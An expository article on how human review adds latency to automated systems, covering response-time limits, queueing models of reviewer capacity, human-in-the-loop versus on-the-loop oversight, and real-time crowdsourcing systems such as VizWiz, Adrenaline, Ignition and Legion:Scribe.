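# The latency cost of human review in automated systems, and when review becomes infeasible

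## Response-time limits and how long human review takes

The latency cost of human review is the delay while an automated system waits for a person to answer, check or approve something, plus any harm that delay causes. For example, when a shopper scans a bottle of wine at a self-service supermarket till, the till stops until an assistant comes over, looks at the shopper and approves the sale. The judgment takes perhaps two seconds, and most of the delay comes from the assistant being busy at another till. If the wait is too long, the shopper leaves the wine behind or the line backs up into the aisle. Designers have built the same kind of stop into phone apps, cars, payment systems and programming tools, often because the automation was not yet good enough to run alone.

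*Latency* is the time from a request to a usable answer, including waiting, human work and transmission. A product's *response-time limit* is the longest latency possible before the answer loses its value or harm occurs. The *escalation rate* is the share of cases that the automated system passes to a person. *Handling time* is the time one person spends on one request, and *utilisation* is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming requests take up. A *safe fallback* is what the system does if no human answer arrives in time. A shop till can refuse the sale, which does little harm, but a car in moving traffic has no equally harmless fallback.

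### Where the limits come from

The thresholds that designers quote for interactive products go back to *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968). Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, listed seventeen kinds of response that a person at a terminal might wait for and gave most of them a limit. A key press should register within 0.1 seconds, and a routine request in the middle of a task should be answered within two seconds. A delay of around fifteen seconds rules out conversational interaction, so the system should free the user to do something else.

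Miller argued from short-term memory that delays are easier to bear once a step is complete. Someone looking up a telephone number, for example, has to remember the name while searching, so an interruption during the search does more damage than one after the number has been found. Miller also thought that efficiency drops suddenly at certain delays and stays flat between them. For some tasks, a ten-second system may be no better than one that takes a minute, or five, because the user's attention has already moved elsewhere. Cutting human review from sixty seconds to thirty may therefore take great effort and barely help the user.

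Most designers know the shorter list of response-time limits that the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen gave in a 1993 book: 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds. Nielsen (2024) explains each limit in *Time Scales of UX*. Below a tenth of a second, people feel that they caused the result themselves. Below one second, they notice the delay but keep their train of thought. After about ten seconds with nothing happening, they lose hold of their goal and its context and have to find their place again. Nielsen adds that customers expect an answer within about a day when a question needs a human. The limit therefore depends partly on whether users believe a person or a machine is answering, so a product that looks automatic has to answer in seconds even if people are doing the work.

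Dubuc (2018), in *Magic numbers*, traced the citations for Miller's and Nielsen's figures and found no measurements behind them. Dubuc contrasted the 0.1-second rule with a 2017 study by Forch, Franke, Rauh and Krems, in which twenty students using a mouse had latency detection thresholds between 34 and 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. Dubuc is right about the evidence but a little hard on Miller, who called the estimates "best calculated guesses" and asked for tests with practised users doing real work.

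In a 1984 review of the experiments that followed, Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, concluded that frequent users prefer responses of under a second for most tasks and get more done as responses get faster, though errors rise when responses come too quickly or too slowly. This evidence supports the general benefit of faster responses much more strongly than it supports the exact cut-offs. The uncertainty about cut-offs matters less for human review, because a review that takes a minute exceeds both a ten-second limit and a fifteen-second one.

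Spoken products face a tighter limit, and this one is based on measurement. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) used video recordings of natural conversation to time the gap between yes-or-no questions and their answers in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. They found that speakers of all ten avoid both talking over each other and leaving silence. A later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, gives the mean gap as 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers fastest at about 7 and Danish speakers slowest at about 469. The typical gap may be even shorter. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld that found an average of 59 milliseconds.

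To keep to the natural pace of conversation, a listener must predict how the other person's turn will end and prepare a reply while it is still going on, because planning a single word takes 600 milliseconds or more, as Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. Someone who waited for silence would need about 200 milliseconds to recognise it and another 350 to choose between two answers already prepared. A reviewer who receives a customer's sentence only after it has ended therefore cannot keep that pace, even with an instant connection and no queue.

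Such a reviewer has only as long as the other speaker will tolerate silence, which is not long. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, and they describe a telephone caller who took two seconds of silence to mean "no". According to Miller, a silence becomes embarrassing at about four seconds.

Miller distinguished psychological needs like these from operating needs, such as an aeroplane's need to stay above its stall speed. Designers can sometimes relax a limit that comes from impatience. In *Progress Indicators Ease the Wait*, Nielsen describes a 1985 experiment in which Brad Myers had 48 students run computer searches with and without a progress bar. 86% preferred having the bar, even though it didn't make the searches faster. For AI agents that work for minutes or hours, Nielsen advises designers to assume that the user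 has walked away and to send a notification when the job finishes. A progress bar can't relax an operating limit, however. For example, a car stopped in a junction blocks the traffic behind it even if its passenger is content to wait.

### What a human answer consists of

The time human review takes has five parts. The system sends the request and its evidence to the reviewer. The request waits until a reviewer is free. The reviewer works to understand the situation, then decides. Finally, the answer travels back and takes effect.

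Sending evidence to a reviewer often takes little time, but a ten-second clip still takes ten seconds to watch at normal speed. The situation may also change during the review. A reviewer's answer about whether a lane is clear describes the lane as it was when the camera recorded it.

Reviewers can usually decide a case quickly once they understand it, but understanding it takes longer because they come from another case and know nothing about this one. For AI-written documents, *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) separates the work into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what sort of statement a passage is (a report of fact, an inference, an opinion) and therefore which standard it has to meet. Judgment applies that standard. Response is what the institution then has to do, such as drafting a reasoned rejection.

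Naito argues that more accurate models tend to reduce only the work of judging outputs, largely because reviewers who rarely see errors check less carefully. Triage remains necessary because a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement, and the work of responding grows with the number of outputs reviewers accept. The argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, and is not backed by measurements. If it also applies to faster settings, better automation may lower the escalation rate without making each escalated case quicker to review.

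Of the five components, only the wait for a free reviewer depends on other people's requests. Even a skilled reviewer with an excellent screen cannot begin until the previous case is done. Operators can reduce this wait by paying people to stand idle, an arrangement called a retainer pool. Without one, the wait can easily exceed the other four components combined, and it does not appear in a demonstration with a single user.

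### Two tests of feasibility

Review that holds up an action has to pass a latency test and a capacity test.

A system passes the latency test if the slow tail of its total time fits within the response-time limit. The average is the wrong figure to check, because with a mean of eight seconds, a quarter of requests can easily miss a ten-second limit. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe the failure as a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs faster than a person can understand and react. Their example is a car's fuel injection, which is too fast for anyone to supervise as it runs.

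The capacity test asks whether work arrives more slowly than reviewers can finish it. Naito writes this as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one of them takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The hypothesis lies in treating review as a quantity of time that someone can fix and add up; once that is granted, the rest is arithmetic.

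A review service can be fast enough for each case without having the capacity to handle all of them, or the reverse. An expert who spends an hour on each of three cases a day has spare capacity but is too slow to help a caller waiting on the phone. A hundred moderators who each clear a case every five seconds are fast enough for many purposes, but they fall behind when more than twenty cases arrive per second.

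Between these extremes, the amount of spare capacity determines how long people wait. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002), in *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, describe queueing models as the standard support tools of call-centre management, and the usual starting point is the Erlang C formula. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each of c reviewers finishes requests at an average rate μ. The load is a = λ/μ and utilisation is ρ = a/c. The probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy is then

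$$P_{\text{wait}}=\frac{\dfrac{a^{c}}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^{k}}{k!}+\dfrac{a^{c}}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

and two further results follow from it:

$$\text{mean wait}=\frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu-\lambda},\qquad \Pr(\text{wait}>t)=P_{\text{wait}}\,e^{-(c\mu-\lambda)t}$$

The term cμ − λ is spare capacity, the number of additional requests per minute the reviewers could handle. Because it is in the denominator, the wait at least doubles whenever spare capacity halves, and it grows without limit as spare capacity approaches zero. This happens because random arrivals come in clumps. Reviewers cannot use the idle time between clumps to work ahead, but unfinished requests carry over, so when spare capacity is low they are still clearing one clump when the next arrives.

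Take ten reviewers who need 20 seconds per request on average. Each finishes three a minute, and together they can finish thirty.

| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Share that must wait | Mean wait | Share waiting over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4% | 0.1 seconds | under 1% |
| 24 | 80% | 41% | 4 seconds | 15% |
| 27 | 90% | 67% | 13 seconds | 41% |
| 29 | 97% | 88% | 53 seconds | 75% |
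| 36 | over 100% | eventually all | grows without limit | eventually all |

Increasing demand by about a fifth, from 24 to 29 requests a minute, makes the mean wait thirteen times as long. At a third of a minute each, 29 requests take 9.7 of the 10 reviewer-minutes available. Naito's inequality still holds, but three-quarters of users wait more than ten seconds for a review to start. An institution that counts its work by the month can operate this close to capacity, but a product with a user waiting has to stay well below it.

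The table covers only the wait. With the reviewers' work included, a request in the 24-a-minute case takes 24 seconds on average. Handling times vary, however, and under the formula's assumption about how they vary, 29% of requests would miss a 30-second limit. One in twenty would take longer than 67 seconds, and one in a hundred longer than 99.

At 36 requests a minute, the queue never reaches a steady state, because the backlog grows by six a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 60 others ahead of it and waits two minutes. After an hour, it has 360 ahead and waits twelve. Little's law, which Naito also uses, gives the expected delay as the backlog divided by throughput. If demand drops back to 24 a minute after that hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only six a minute, so they need another hour to clear it. Surges like this happen when one event affects many machines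 at once, as in the backlog of requests from Waymo's robotaxis.

Larger review teams can keep waits much shorter at the same utilisation. At 80% utilisation, requests wait an average of 80 seconds for a single reviewer but four seconds for a team of ten. A team of 100 could run at 97% utilisation and still keep the average wait to about four seconds. A small service, or one that needs reviewers with a rare language or a professional licence, cannot pool reviewers in this way and has to pay for more idle time per request.

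Erlang C assumes that arrivals are independent and that nobody gives up. Callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for those who stay, so the formula tends to overstate the staff a call centre needs. A machine waiting for permission does not hang up, so this error does not apply to it. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum also stress in *Telephone Call Centers* that the behaviour of customers and employees is closely tied to the performance figures. This is a more serious problem for the formula, because reviewers under pressure change how they work. Naito cites research showing that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that reduce the hours allotted to each application, and that those patents are less valid on average. Overload can therefore make review less thorough without lengthening the queue, and a dashboard that tracks only response times will not show the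 problem.

Naito's main result is that hiring more reviewers, the obvious remedy, delays overload only briefly when demand compounds. If load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, load eventually exceeds capacity. When load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load that reaches reviewers postpones it far longer.

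### Reviewing before, during or after the act

In the cases so far, a *human in the loop* has had to answer or approve before the system could act. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, who define it by the person's causal role. A person in the loop must contribute for there to be any output, while a person on the loop stands outside the normal process and can correct what it produces.

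With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval, so a slow reviewer delays the action, whereas with a person on the loop, the system acts unless stopped, so a slow reviewer may fail to prevent harm. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore spares the user the wait, but the reviewer still has a deadline, which now depends on how soon a mistake does damage. Manheim and Homewood argue that live oversight works only where the supervisor understands the system and can intervene before the damage appears. They doubt that this is possible for AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the developers often cannot foresee.

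A person who must approve every output, whom Faas and colleagues call a gate, provides no oversight if approval is routine. The case of the patent examiners is relevant because a short response-time limit combined with a long queue is likely to produce routine approval.

Reviews also differ in timing. *Synchronous review* happens while the action waits, and *asynchronous review* happens afterwards, from logs, recordings or appeals. Faas and colleagues use "synchronous" more broadly, for any real-time monitoring. Their study used asynchronous review. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. No student waited for a tutor, but corrections came too late for the student who had read the faulty answer, the feedback went into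 the model only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work changed anything.

Reviewing afterwards makes most sense where someone can undo the mistake. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that misses a fraudulent transfer as it happens but can sometimes still catch it in time to reverse it. Asynchronous review therefore also has a response-time limit, which is how long the action stays reversible. This may be hours or days for a transfer, but it is zero for a collision.

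When a system must wait for a reviewer's answer and the answer does not arrive in time, the outcome depends on the fallback, and a fallback that is safe in one use may not be safe in another. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose failsafe is to pull to the side and await instructions. This assumes that someone is present to notice a problem, but there may be nobody inside if the operator starts using the car to deliver parcels.

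Decisions about where to put a person therefore turn on more than speed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writing about software security, lists time-criticality and reversibility alongside consequence, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. For products whose operators have already tried human review, the questions can be more historical:

1. What was the response-time limit, and did it come from a user's patience or from harm in the world?
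2. How long did the human answer take, counting the queue and the slowest cases?
3. What did the system do when no answer arrived in time, and was that safe?
4. Which strategy did the operator try in order to close the gap?
5. What was the result, and what did the operator or the user give up to get it?

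## Keeping crowd workers on call: VizWiz and Adrenaline

In the early 2010s, several groups of computer scientists built phone apps that sent difficult questions to paid strangers on the internet while the user waited. They hired the strangers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market where a customer posts a small task with a price, often a few cents, and any registered worker can take it. Early customers mostly posted large batches, such as thousands of pictures to label, and could wait hours or days for the results.

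An ordinary task started slowly because workers had to find it themselves. They searched a page that sorted tasks by age, pay or the number available, so a new task sat there until someone happened to notice it. That person then had to accept the task and read the instructions. *Crowds in Two Seconds* (Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues, 2011) put the waits in earlier systems at between twenty seconds and twenty minutes. The lower figure came from VizWiz, an app for blind people, whose designers had already worked hard to reduce the delay.

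### VizWiz and quikTurkit

*VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) presented an app that lets a blind user photograph something, speak a question about it and hear several workers' answers read aloud. The alternative at the time was text-reading software that cost about $1,000. The software was faster when it worked, but it could only read out a whole menu, whereas a VizWiz user could ask for the price of the cheapest salad.

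A program named quikTurkit found the workers:

1. When the user opens the app, the phone signals to a server that a question may be coming. Users in the field study took 78 seconds on average to take a picture, record a question and send both, and quikTurkit used that time to recruit.
2. quikTurkit posts up to 64 times as many tasks as it needs, a few at a time, so that some are always near the top of the list of new tasks. It also varies their titles and rewards to fill more of the first page.
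3. Each worker who accepts has to answer three questions. If no new question has arrived, the worker gets old ones from earlier users, which keep the worker on the page.
4. After every answer, the server gives the worker whichever question has the fewest answers, so a new question goes straight to the front. Several workers answer it, and the user hears the first answer without waiting for the others.

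Eleven blind iPhone users, aged 22 to 55, tried VizWiz for a week and asked 82 questions. The first answer took 133 seconds on average, with a standard deviation just as large. One user learned the value of a banknote in 24 seconds, while another waited 183 seconds to hear that a can held chickpeas. When a user asked what temperature the oven was set to, three workers answered 425, 400 and 450 degrees over about two minutes, and the user had to choose among them.

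The first answer was correct for 87% of questions, and every question had a correct answer by the third answer. Bigham and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it accurately explained why a photograph was unusable. Only 67% of the photographs contained the information the user wanted, and most of the others were too dark or too blurred.

Bad photographs also slowed the workers down. Workers took an average of 105 seconds on questions they could answer from the photograph and 170 seconds on the others. The average fell to 67 seconds when the photograph was usable and the software had transcribed the spoken question correctly. Only seven questions met both conditions, but the difference suggests that much of the delay came from workers trying to understand the request. A user could wait nearly three minutes to learn that a picture was blurred, whereas automatic tools failed often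 but quickly enough for the user to try again. Bigham and colleagues therefore made the second version of the app warn users about dark or blurred pictures before sending them.

Three of the participants used this second version for a day, while quikTurkit kept a pool of about eight workers busy around the clock. They asked 15 questions and got a correct answer in 27 seconds on average. The pool cost $4.67 an hour, or about $112 for the day. That was more than $7 a question, compared with 7 cents in the field study. The workers gave about 700 answers an hour, nearly all of them to old questions. Bigham and colleagues point out that the same pool could have served many more users, so the cost of each question depended mostly on how many people were asking.

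### The retainer pool

Bernstein and colleagues replaced the old questions with a small payment for waiting. In their retainer pool, a worker accepts a task in advance, reads the instructions and leaves the browser tab open while doing other jobs. When a request arrives, the tab plays a chime and shows an alert, which the worker dismisses before starting. Workers usually earned between half a cent and one cent a minute for waiting, so keeping one on retainer could cost as little as 30 cents an hour.

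To see how quickly people came back, Bernstein and colleagues had 280 workers wait for a simple task, which was to click on every verb in a paragraph. They told the workers the maximum wait, which ranged from thirty seconds to thirty minutes. Between the shortest and longest maximum waits, the median response time to the alert rose from 1.8 to 10.3 seconds, and the share of workers who completed the task fell from 87% to 49%.

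A small bonus made up for most of the decline in attention. With a ten-minute limit, 25% of workers responded within two seconds. When Bernstein and colleagues added a three-cent bonus for responding that quickly to the twelve-cent payment, 61% did.

The "two seconds" in the paper's title is therefore how long it takes about half the workers in a well-designed pool to dismiss an alert. In the first experiment, the median worker needed another 3.4 seconds to click on the first verb, and some workers never returned. Bernstein and colleagues recommend keeping eight workers on retainer to have five within three seconds.

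Recruiting workers quickly does not shorten the work. In Puppeteer, another of the group's prototypes, workers posed figures for an illustrator by dragging points on an image. With eight workers on retainer, a worker moved the first point 2.1 seconds after the request, but the first finished figure took 25 seconds.

### Rapid refinement

Adrenaline was a phone camera that needed fast recruitment and fast work. Because inexperienced photographers often press the shutter at the wrong moment, Adrenaline filmed for ten seconds and workers chose the best frame. Bernstein and colleagues wanted the photograph ready within ten to twelve seconds, while the user was still paying attention. They didn't give workers a strict time limit because, in their experience, this caused stress and produced poor results.

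They instead developed a method called rapid refinement. It relies on most workers finding roughly the right part of a film quickly, then taking a while to settle on one frame. Each worker moves a slider along the film from a random starting point, without seeing where anyone else is looking. Once at least a third of the workers have stayed within the same quarter of the film for two seconds, the software confines everyone to that quarter. It then applies the same rule to the shorter film. Ten seconds of film become 2.5 seconds, then about 0.6, then about 0.16, and after three or four rounds one frame is left, without any worker having to commit to a final choice.

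In a typical run, the first worker arrived 2.2 seconds after the request, and the first round ended at about ten seconds. Later rounds took about 0.75 seconds each, because the workers were often already close to agreement.

For the evaluation, 24 people shot three films each and later rated the resulting stills on a nine-point scale. Bernstein and colleagues compared rapid refinement with four other ways of choosing a frame. Two used the same kind of workers. One of these took the first worker's choice, and the other had eight workers vote on the first three choices. In the remaining two, the frame was chosen by a professional photographer or by the software that YouTube used to pick thumbnails.

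| Method | Median time | Mean time | Standard deviation of time | Mean rating | Cost per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid refinement | 11.6 s | 12.6 s | 4.3 s | 5.8 | 22 cents |
| First worker's choice | 13.6 s | 16.3 s | 9.8 s | 5.9 | 22 cents |
| Three choices and a vote | 41.9 s | 45.3 s | 14.0 s | 6.6 | 53 cents |
| Professional photographer | – | – | – | 6.4 | – |
| YouTube's software | – | – | – | 4.9 | – |

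Rapid refinement was only two seconds faster at the median than taking the first worker's choice, and its photographs were no better. Its main advantage was consistent speed, whereas the speed of the first worker's choice depended on whether the pool contained someone fast. A request one standard deviation slower than average took about 17 seconds with rapid refinement and 26 seconds with the first worker's choice. The vote produced the highest-rated photographs, but it took far too long for a camera. The ratings varied so widely that Bernstein and colleagues were cautious about all the differences in quality. With rapid refinement, the software often detected agreement in the later rounds before workers had looked around properly.

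These times also depend on having enough workers already waiting. Bernstein and colleagues released each film only once five workers were ready, which happened about every 45 seconds. Adrenaline passed the latency test, but at that rate it could handle only about 80 photographs an hour, fewer than the guests at one wedding might take.

### How many workers to keep waiting

Bernstein, Karger and colleagues (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, calculated how large a retainer pool should be. In their model, each request takes one worker out of the pool and the system immediately begins to recruit a replacement. A request that finds the pool empty does not join a queue, as it would under Erlang C. The system handles it separately, after a delay. The chance of this is given by the Erlang loss formula, which also describes how often callers hear a busy signal on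 a telephone system with a fixed number of lines:

$$\pi(c)=\frac{\rho^{c}/c!}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{c}\rho^{i}/i!}$$

Here c is the size of the full pool, and ρ is the average number of requests that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one replacement.

Suppose that recruiting a replacement takes six seconds, roughly what earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk had found, and that a request arrives every twelve seconds on average, so ρ is 0.5. With one worker in the pool, 33% of requests have to wait. With two workers 7.7% do, and with three 1.3% do, so a customer who wants fewer than 5% of requests to wait needs three. On average, about 2.5 of the three workers are waiting for a request. At half a cent a minute each, they cost 75 cents an hour, or a quarter of a cent for each of the 300 requests. If only one request arrived each hour, even a pool of one would cost 30 cents per request.

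Real pools perform worse than this. Between 10% and 20% of workers on retainer never responded to the alert. In the example, that is a much larger risk than an empty pool, so the system needs to call someone else if the first worker is slow. The formula holds for any pattern of recruitment times for replacement workers, but it requires requests to arrive independently of one another, although Bernstein and colleagues write that it holds for any pattern of arrivals. If requests come in bursts, the pool will be empty more often than the formula predicts.

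Customers can reduce the cost by sharing workers, as Bernstein and colleagues propose. Ten services like the one in the example need thirty workers if each has its own pool. Nine shared workers are enough to keep the chance of a miss below 5%, provided every worker can do all ten kinds of task.

The 2012 paper also introduced "precruitment", calling workers back shortly before a request arrives. In the experiment, fifty workers waited on retainer for a minute, responded to an alert and then watched a loading screen for up to twenty seconds until a cartoon mole appeared for them to click on. Across 373 trials, workers took a median of 0.50 seconds after the mole appeared to start moving the mouse towards it. When the mole appeared as soon as workers responded, as in an ordinary retainer pool, they took a median of 1.36 seconds after the alert to start moving the mouse towards it. Workers who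 had watched the loading screen for twenty seconds reacted about as fast as those who had just arrived.

The half-second figure is how long workers took to start playing a game, and Bernstein and colleagues admit that a game may hold people's attention better than most work. Precruitment would not shorten the time needed to answer a difficult question. It also requires some warning that a request is coming. VizWiz had this warning because users opened the camera before they asked anything. A busy service can rely on its average traffic instead, but a quiet service with no such signal would often have to pay workers and send them away without a task.

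### Ten months of Ignition

Huang and Bigham (2017) describe a service with this problem in *A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study of On-Demand Recruiting for Low-Latency Crowdsourcing*. Their system, Ignition, recruited workers for Chorus, a chat assistant staffed by people. Between July 2016 and April 2017, 122 users held 745 conversations, or about two and a half a day.

Ignition recruited workers from a retainer pool and through new tasks posted on Mechanical Turk. A conversation could begin with one worker and had room for five, but Ignition aimed to recruit eight. It took up to six from the pool and posted tasks for the rest. Workers who arrived after the conversation was full went into the pool for the next one. They earned about 25 cents for a wait of up to 33 minutes and had to respond to an alert within twenty seconds.

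Workers on retainer responded in 7.7 seconds on average, and in most months more than 80% of them responded. Posting tasks was much slower. When nobody was waiting and Ignition posted tasks for eight workers, the first arrived within 80 seconds in 79% of cases. About half of all postings happened with the pool empty, so Ignition saved money by making many users wait about as long as they would have with the original VizWiz. Huang and Bigham recommend the method for applications that can tolerate response times of 30 seconds to two minutes.

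A permanent pool of five would have avoided most of these delays, at an estimated cost of $65 a day, or about $2,000 a month. With so few conversations, that comes to roughly $26 per conversation before anyone has done any work. Huang and Bigham calculated this cost without running such a pool, and they did not test posting alone in a separate trial, so the three methods were not compared under controlled conditions. Ignition's records show how much waiting is wasted when a service is quiet. Of 6,823 assignments, 46% ended without a conversation and only 9% involved a wait that led to one, so about five out of six waits produced no conversation.

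Even the $2,000 estimate depends on very low pay. Huang and Bigham surveyed 101 of the workers, whose main complaint about retainer tasks was the pay for waiting. They liked being free to do other things while they waited, and 79% usually worked on other tasks. One mentioned a customer who paid 50 cents for ten minutes. At that rate, a permanent pool of five would cost about $13,000 a month.

### What blind users have in 2026

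A service that relies on volunteers can keep a very large pool on call without paying for idle time. Be My Eyes, an app launched in 2015, connects blind people with sighted volunteers by live video. In March, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had passed 1 million blind or low-vision users and 10 million volunteers. Most calls last one to five minutes, longer than a VizWiz worker spent on a question, but the volunteer can ask the caller to move the camera. Several VizWiz users had wanted this kind of conversation.

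The app notifies volunteers in batches until someone answers. Any one volunteer can ignore the notification because there are so many others. When the app had 7.4 million volunteers, the company said it handled over a million calls a year, in an interview published by Hadley, an organisation that helps people with vision loss. At that rate, a volunteer would answer about one call every seven years on average.

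Be My Eyes' help page *Long connection time* gives current waiting times ranging from instant to "several seconds or more" and advises callers to try again after a minute. The last published percentage comes from an older article, ITPro's *Twilio powers Be My Eyes app to aid the visually impaired*, which put 90% of connections within 30 seconds when the app had about three million volunteers. A one-minute wait is now unusual enough that Be My Eyes listed delays of up to 60 seconds among the faults in its *Service incident 2026 06 01* (2026).

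AI can now answer many of the questions that VizWiz sent to workers. Aira, a company that employs professional visual interpreters, offers an AI description of a photograph "within seconds" and lets the user ask an interpreter to check it. Software can also help with the bad photographs that slowed VizWiz down. Google's *September Android Drop* announced a feature that describes what is in front of the camera and tells the user how to reframe the shot. The app ScribeMe gives a running commentary through smart glasses. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes a blind teenager who used it on safari to hear what the animals were doing and how far away they were.

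An automated description can arrive quickly but still take a long time to hear. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported in October that a University of Maryland study found that Be My AI, the automated assistant in Be My Eyes, often gives long answers when users want one specific detail.

People also remain available when a mistake could do harm. A professional supervised live while people tested Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, a prototype that describes a scene as the camera moves. This arrangement is called a human on the loop. In a 2024 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), 69% of respondents said their choice between a person and AI depended on the task, 28% preferred a person, and 3% preferred AI. *Layers of Image Description* (Max Mode, 2025), a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, recommends asking a person about anything that affects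 safety, health or money, such as a medicine label.

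## Splitting tasks and capping time: live captions and rapid labelling

A worker on retainer can start within seconds, but the job may take longer than the user can wait. Once recruitment was fast, researchers tried to shorten this handling time. Some split each job among several people working at once. Others set a pace too fast for careful work and used software to correct the mistakes.

### Dividing speech among typists

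Live captions let deaf and hard-of-hearing people follow lectures, meetings and conversations. They need to appear within about five seconds of the speech. If they come much later, the lecturer is already pointing at another part of the diagram, or somebody else has answered the question. Professional captioners keep up by typing shorthand on special keyboards, which takes two to three years to learn. In 2012 they charged $120 to $200 an hour, and users had to book them in advance.

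An ordinary typist cannot keep up with live speech, because people speak at about 141 words a minute, roughly twice as fast as most people type. In *Real-Time Captioning by Groups of Non-Experts*, Lasecki, Miller and colleagues described Legion:Scribe, a system in which several untrained people type different parts of the same speech and software merges what they type.

Lasecki and colleagues first tried giving each typist a separate piece of audio, but typists needed time to get into the flow of each piece and tended to favour quality over speed. In the final design, everyone hears the whole speech, and the volume shows each person which part to type. A typist hears four seconds at full volume, then six seconds more quietly, and earns more for words from the loud part. With ten typists starting one second apart, four hear the speech at full volume at any moment. The researchers kept the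 loud part short because typists fell further behind with each consecutive word. In tests, people typed just over half the words in their loud periods and about a fifth of the rest.

The software then has to combine fragments that overlap, contain typing errors and arrive out of order. One method, borrowed from how biologists compare DNA sequences, lines up the fragments letter by letter, leaves gaps where someone missed a word, and takes the most common letter in each position. A faster method builds a network of words as people type. Suppose the lecturer says "open the Java code", and three typists enter "open the", "open java" and "the java". The software matches the repeated words, links each word to the one that follows it, and finds the path "open the java". Where typists disagree, it also considers which words usually follow each other in English. Each update takes a few milliseconds.

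For the main test, 20 people captioned four five-minute clips from university lectures on chemistry and electrical engineering. In the table, coverage is the share of spoken words that appeared in the captions within ten seconds, and precision is the share of caption words that the lecturer had said. The word error rate is the total number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

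| Captions from | Mean delay | Coverage | Precision | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional captioner | 4.38 s | 88.5% | 94.7% | 10.9% |
| Legion:Scribe, ten typists | 2.89 s | 74% | 80.3% | 45.1% |
| One untrained typist | – | 29.0% | 87.4% | 60.9% |
| Speech recognition | – | 32.3% | 48% | 63.4% |

The merged captions reached 74% coverage in a setting that favoured completeness. The precision and error rate come from a more balanced setting with 66% coverage. The 93.2% coverage given in the paper's abstract, which is higher than the professional's, is what the ten typists produced between them before merging.

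Legion:Scribe was therefore faster than the professional but much less accurate, and the professional was already within the five-second limit. The typists' main advantages were price and availability. Lasecki and colleagues expected to pay students $8 to $12 an hour, so ten would cost $80 to $120 an hour, and nobody would have to book them. The typists still missed some important words. No one typed "non-aqueous" in one chemistry clip, for example, and the researchers suspected that they were paying too little for long words.

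### Slowing the speech down

*Scribe*, a 2017 retrospective on the project, reports that Mechanical Turk workers in a pilot study typed about 43 words a minute. At a normal speaking rate, they heard eight words in 3.2 seconds but needed about 11 seconds to type them, so the last word appeared eight seconds after the speaker said it.

The researchers' remedy, TimeWarp, plays each worker's own segment at half speed, then plays the rest at one and a half times normal speed until the worker has caught up. In each 13-second cycle, a worker types 3.25 seconds of speech and only listens to the other 9.75, so four groups of workers cover the whole speech.

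Slowing down the audio can help a typist produce captions faster. Half-speed playback delivers the eighth word about three seconds late, but a typist working at 43 words a minute would not reach that word for another three seconds anyway, so the slower audio adds no delay. The typist also no longer has to memorise one phrase while typing another, and can type each word on hearing it instead of waiting for the end of the phrase. In a 2013 study, *Warping Time for More Effective Real-Time Crowdsourcing*, Lasecki, Miller and Bigham found that the method cut the delay per word by about 19% and improved coverage and precision.

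Speech recognition can also produce a first draft for people to correct. According to *Scribe*, this reduces the delay only if the software gets fewer than about 30% of the words wrong. Above that rate, finding and fixing the errors takes more time than the draft saves. The software in the 2012 test had an error rate of 63%, so its drafts would have slowed the typists down.

Automatic captions are now good enough to replace the typists in many settings. In 2025 the French research laboratory Kyutai released a speech recognition model that runs half a second behind the speaker, and a larger, more accurate one that runs 2.5 seconds behind. The larger model gets roughly 6% of words wrong on standard English test recordings. The professional in the 2012 lectures got 11% wrong, but on different recordings, and a lecture hall with students asking questions from the back is a harder test than most.

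### Labelling pictures faster than people can react

A customer with 10,000 pictures to label can set the pace of the work, whereas a live captioner has to keep up with the speaker. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) argued that crowd workers label slowly because customers punish mistakes, often by refusing to pay, so workers check even obvious pictures for tricks. Their method shows each picture for a tenth of a second, and workers press the space bar when they see the target, such as a dog. Workers read in the instructions that they will miss some.

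At this speed the dog has gone before the worker can react. In a calibration test with coloured dots, 1,000 workers took 378 milliseconds on average to press the key, with a standard deviation of 92, so a press usually comes about four pictures late. The software works out which picture the worker meant as follows:

1. The researchers include a few pictures that they have already labelled. The delays after these give the mean reaction time μ and its standard deviation σ.
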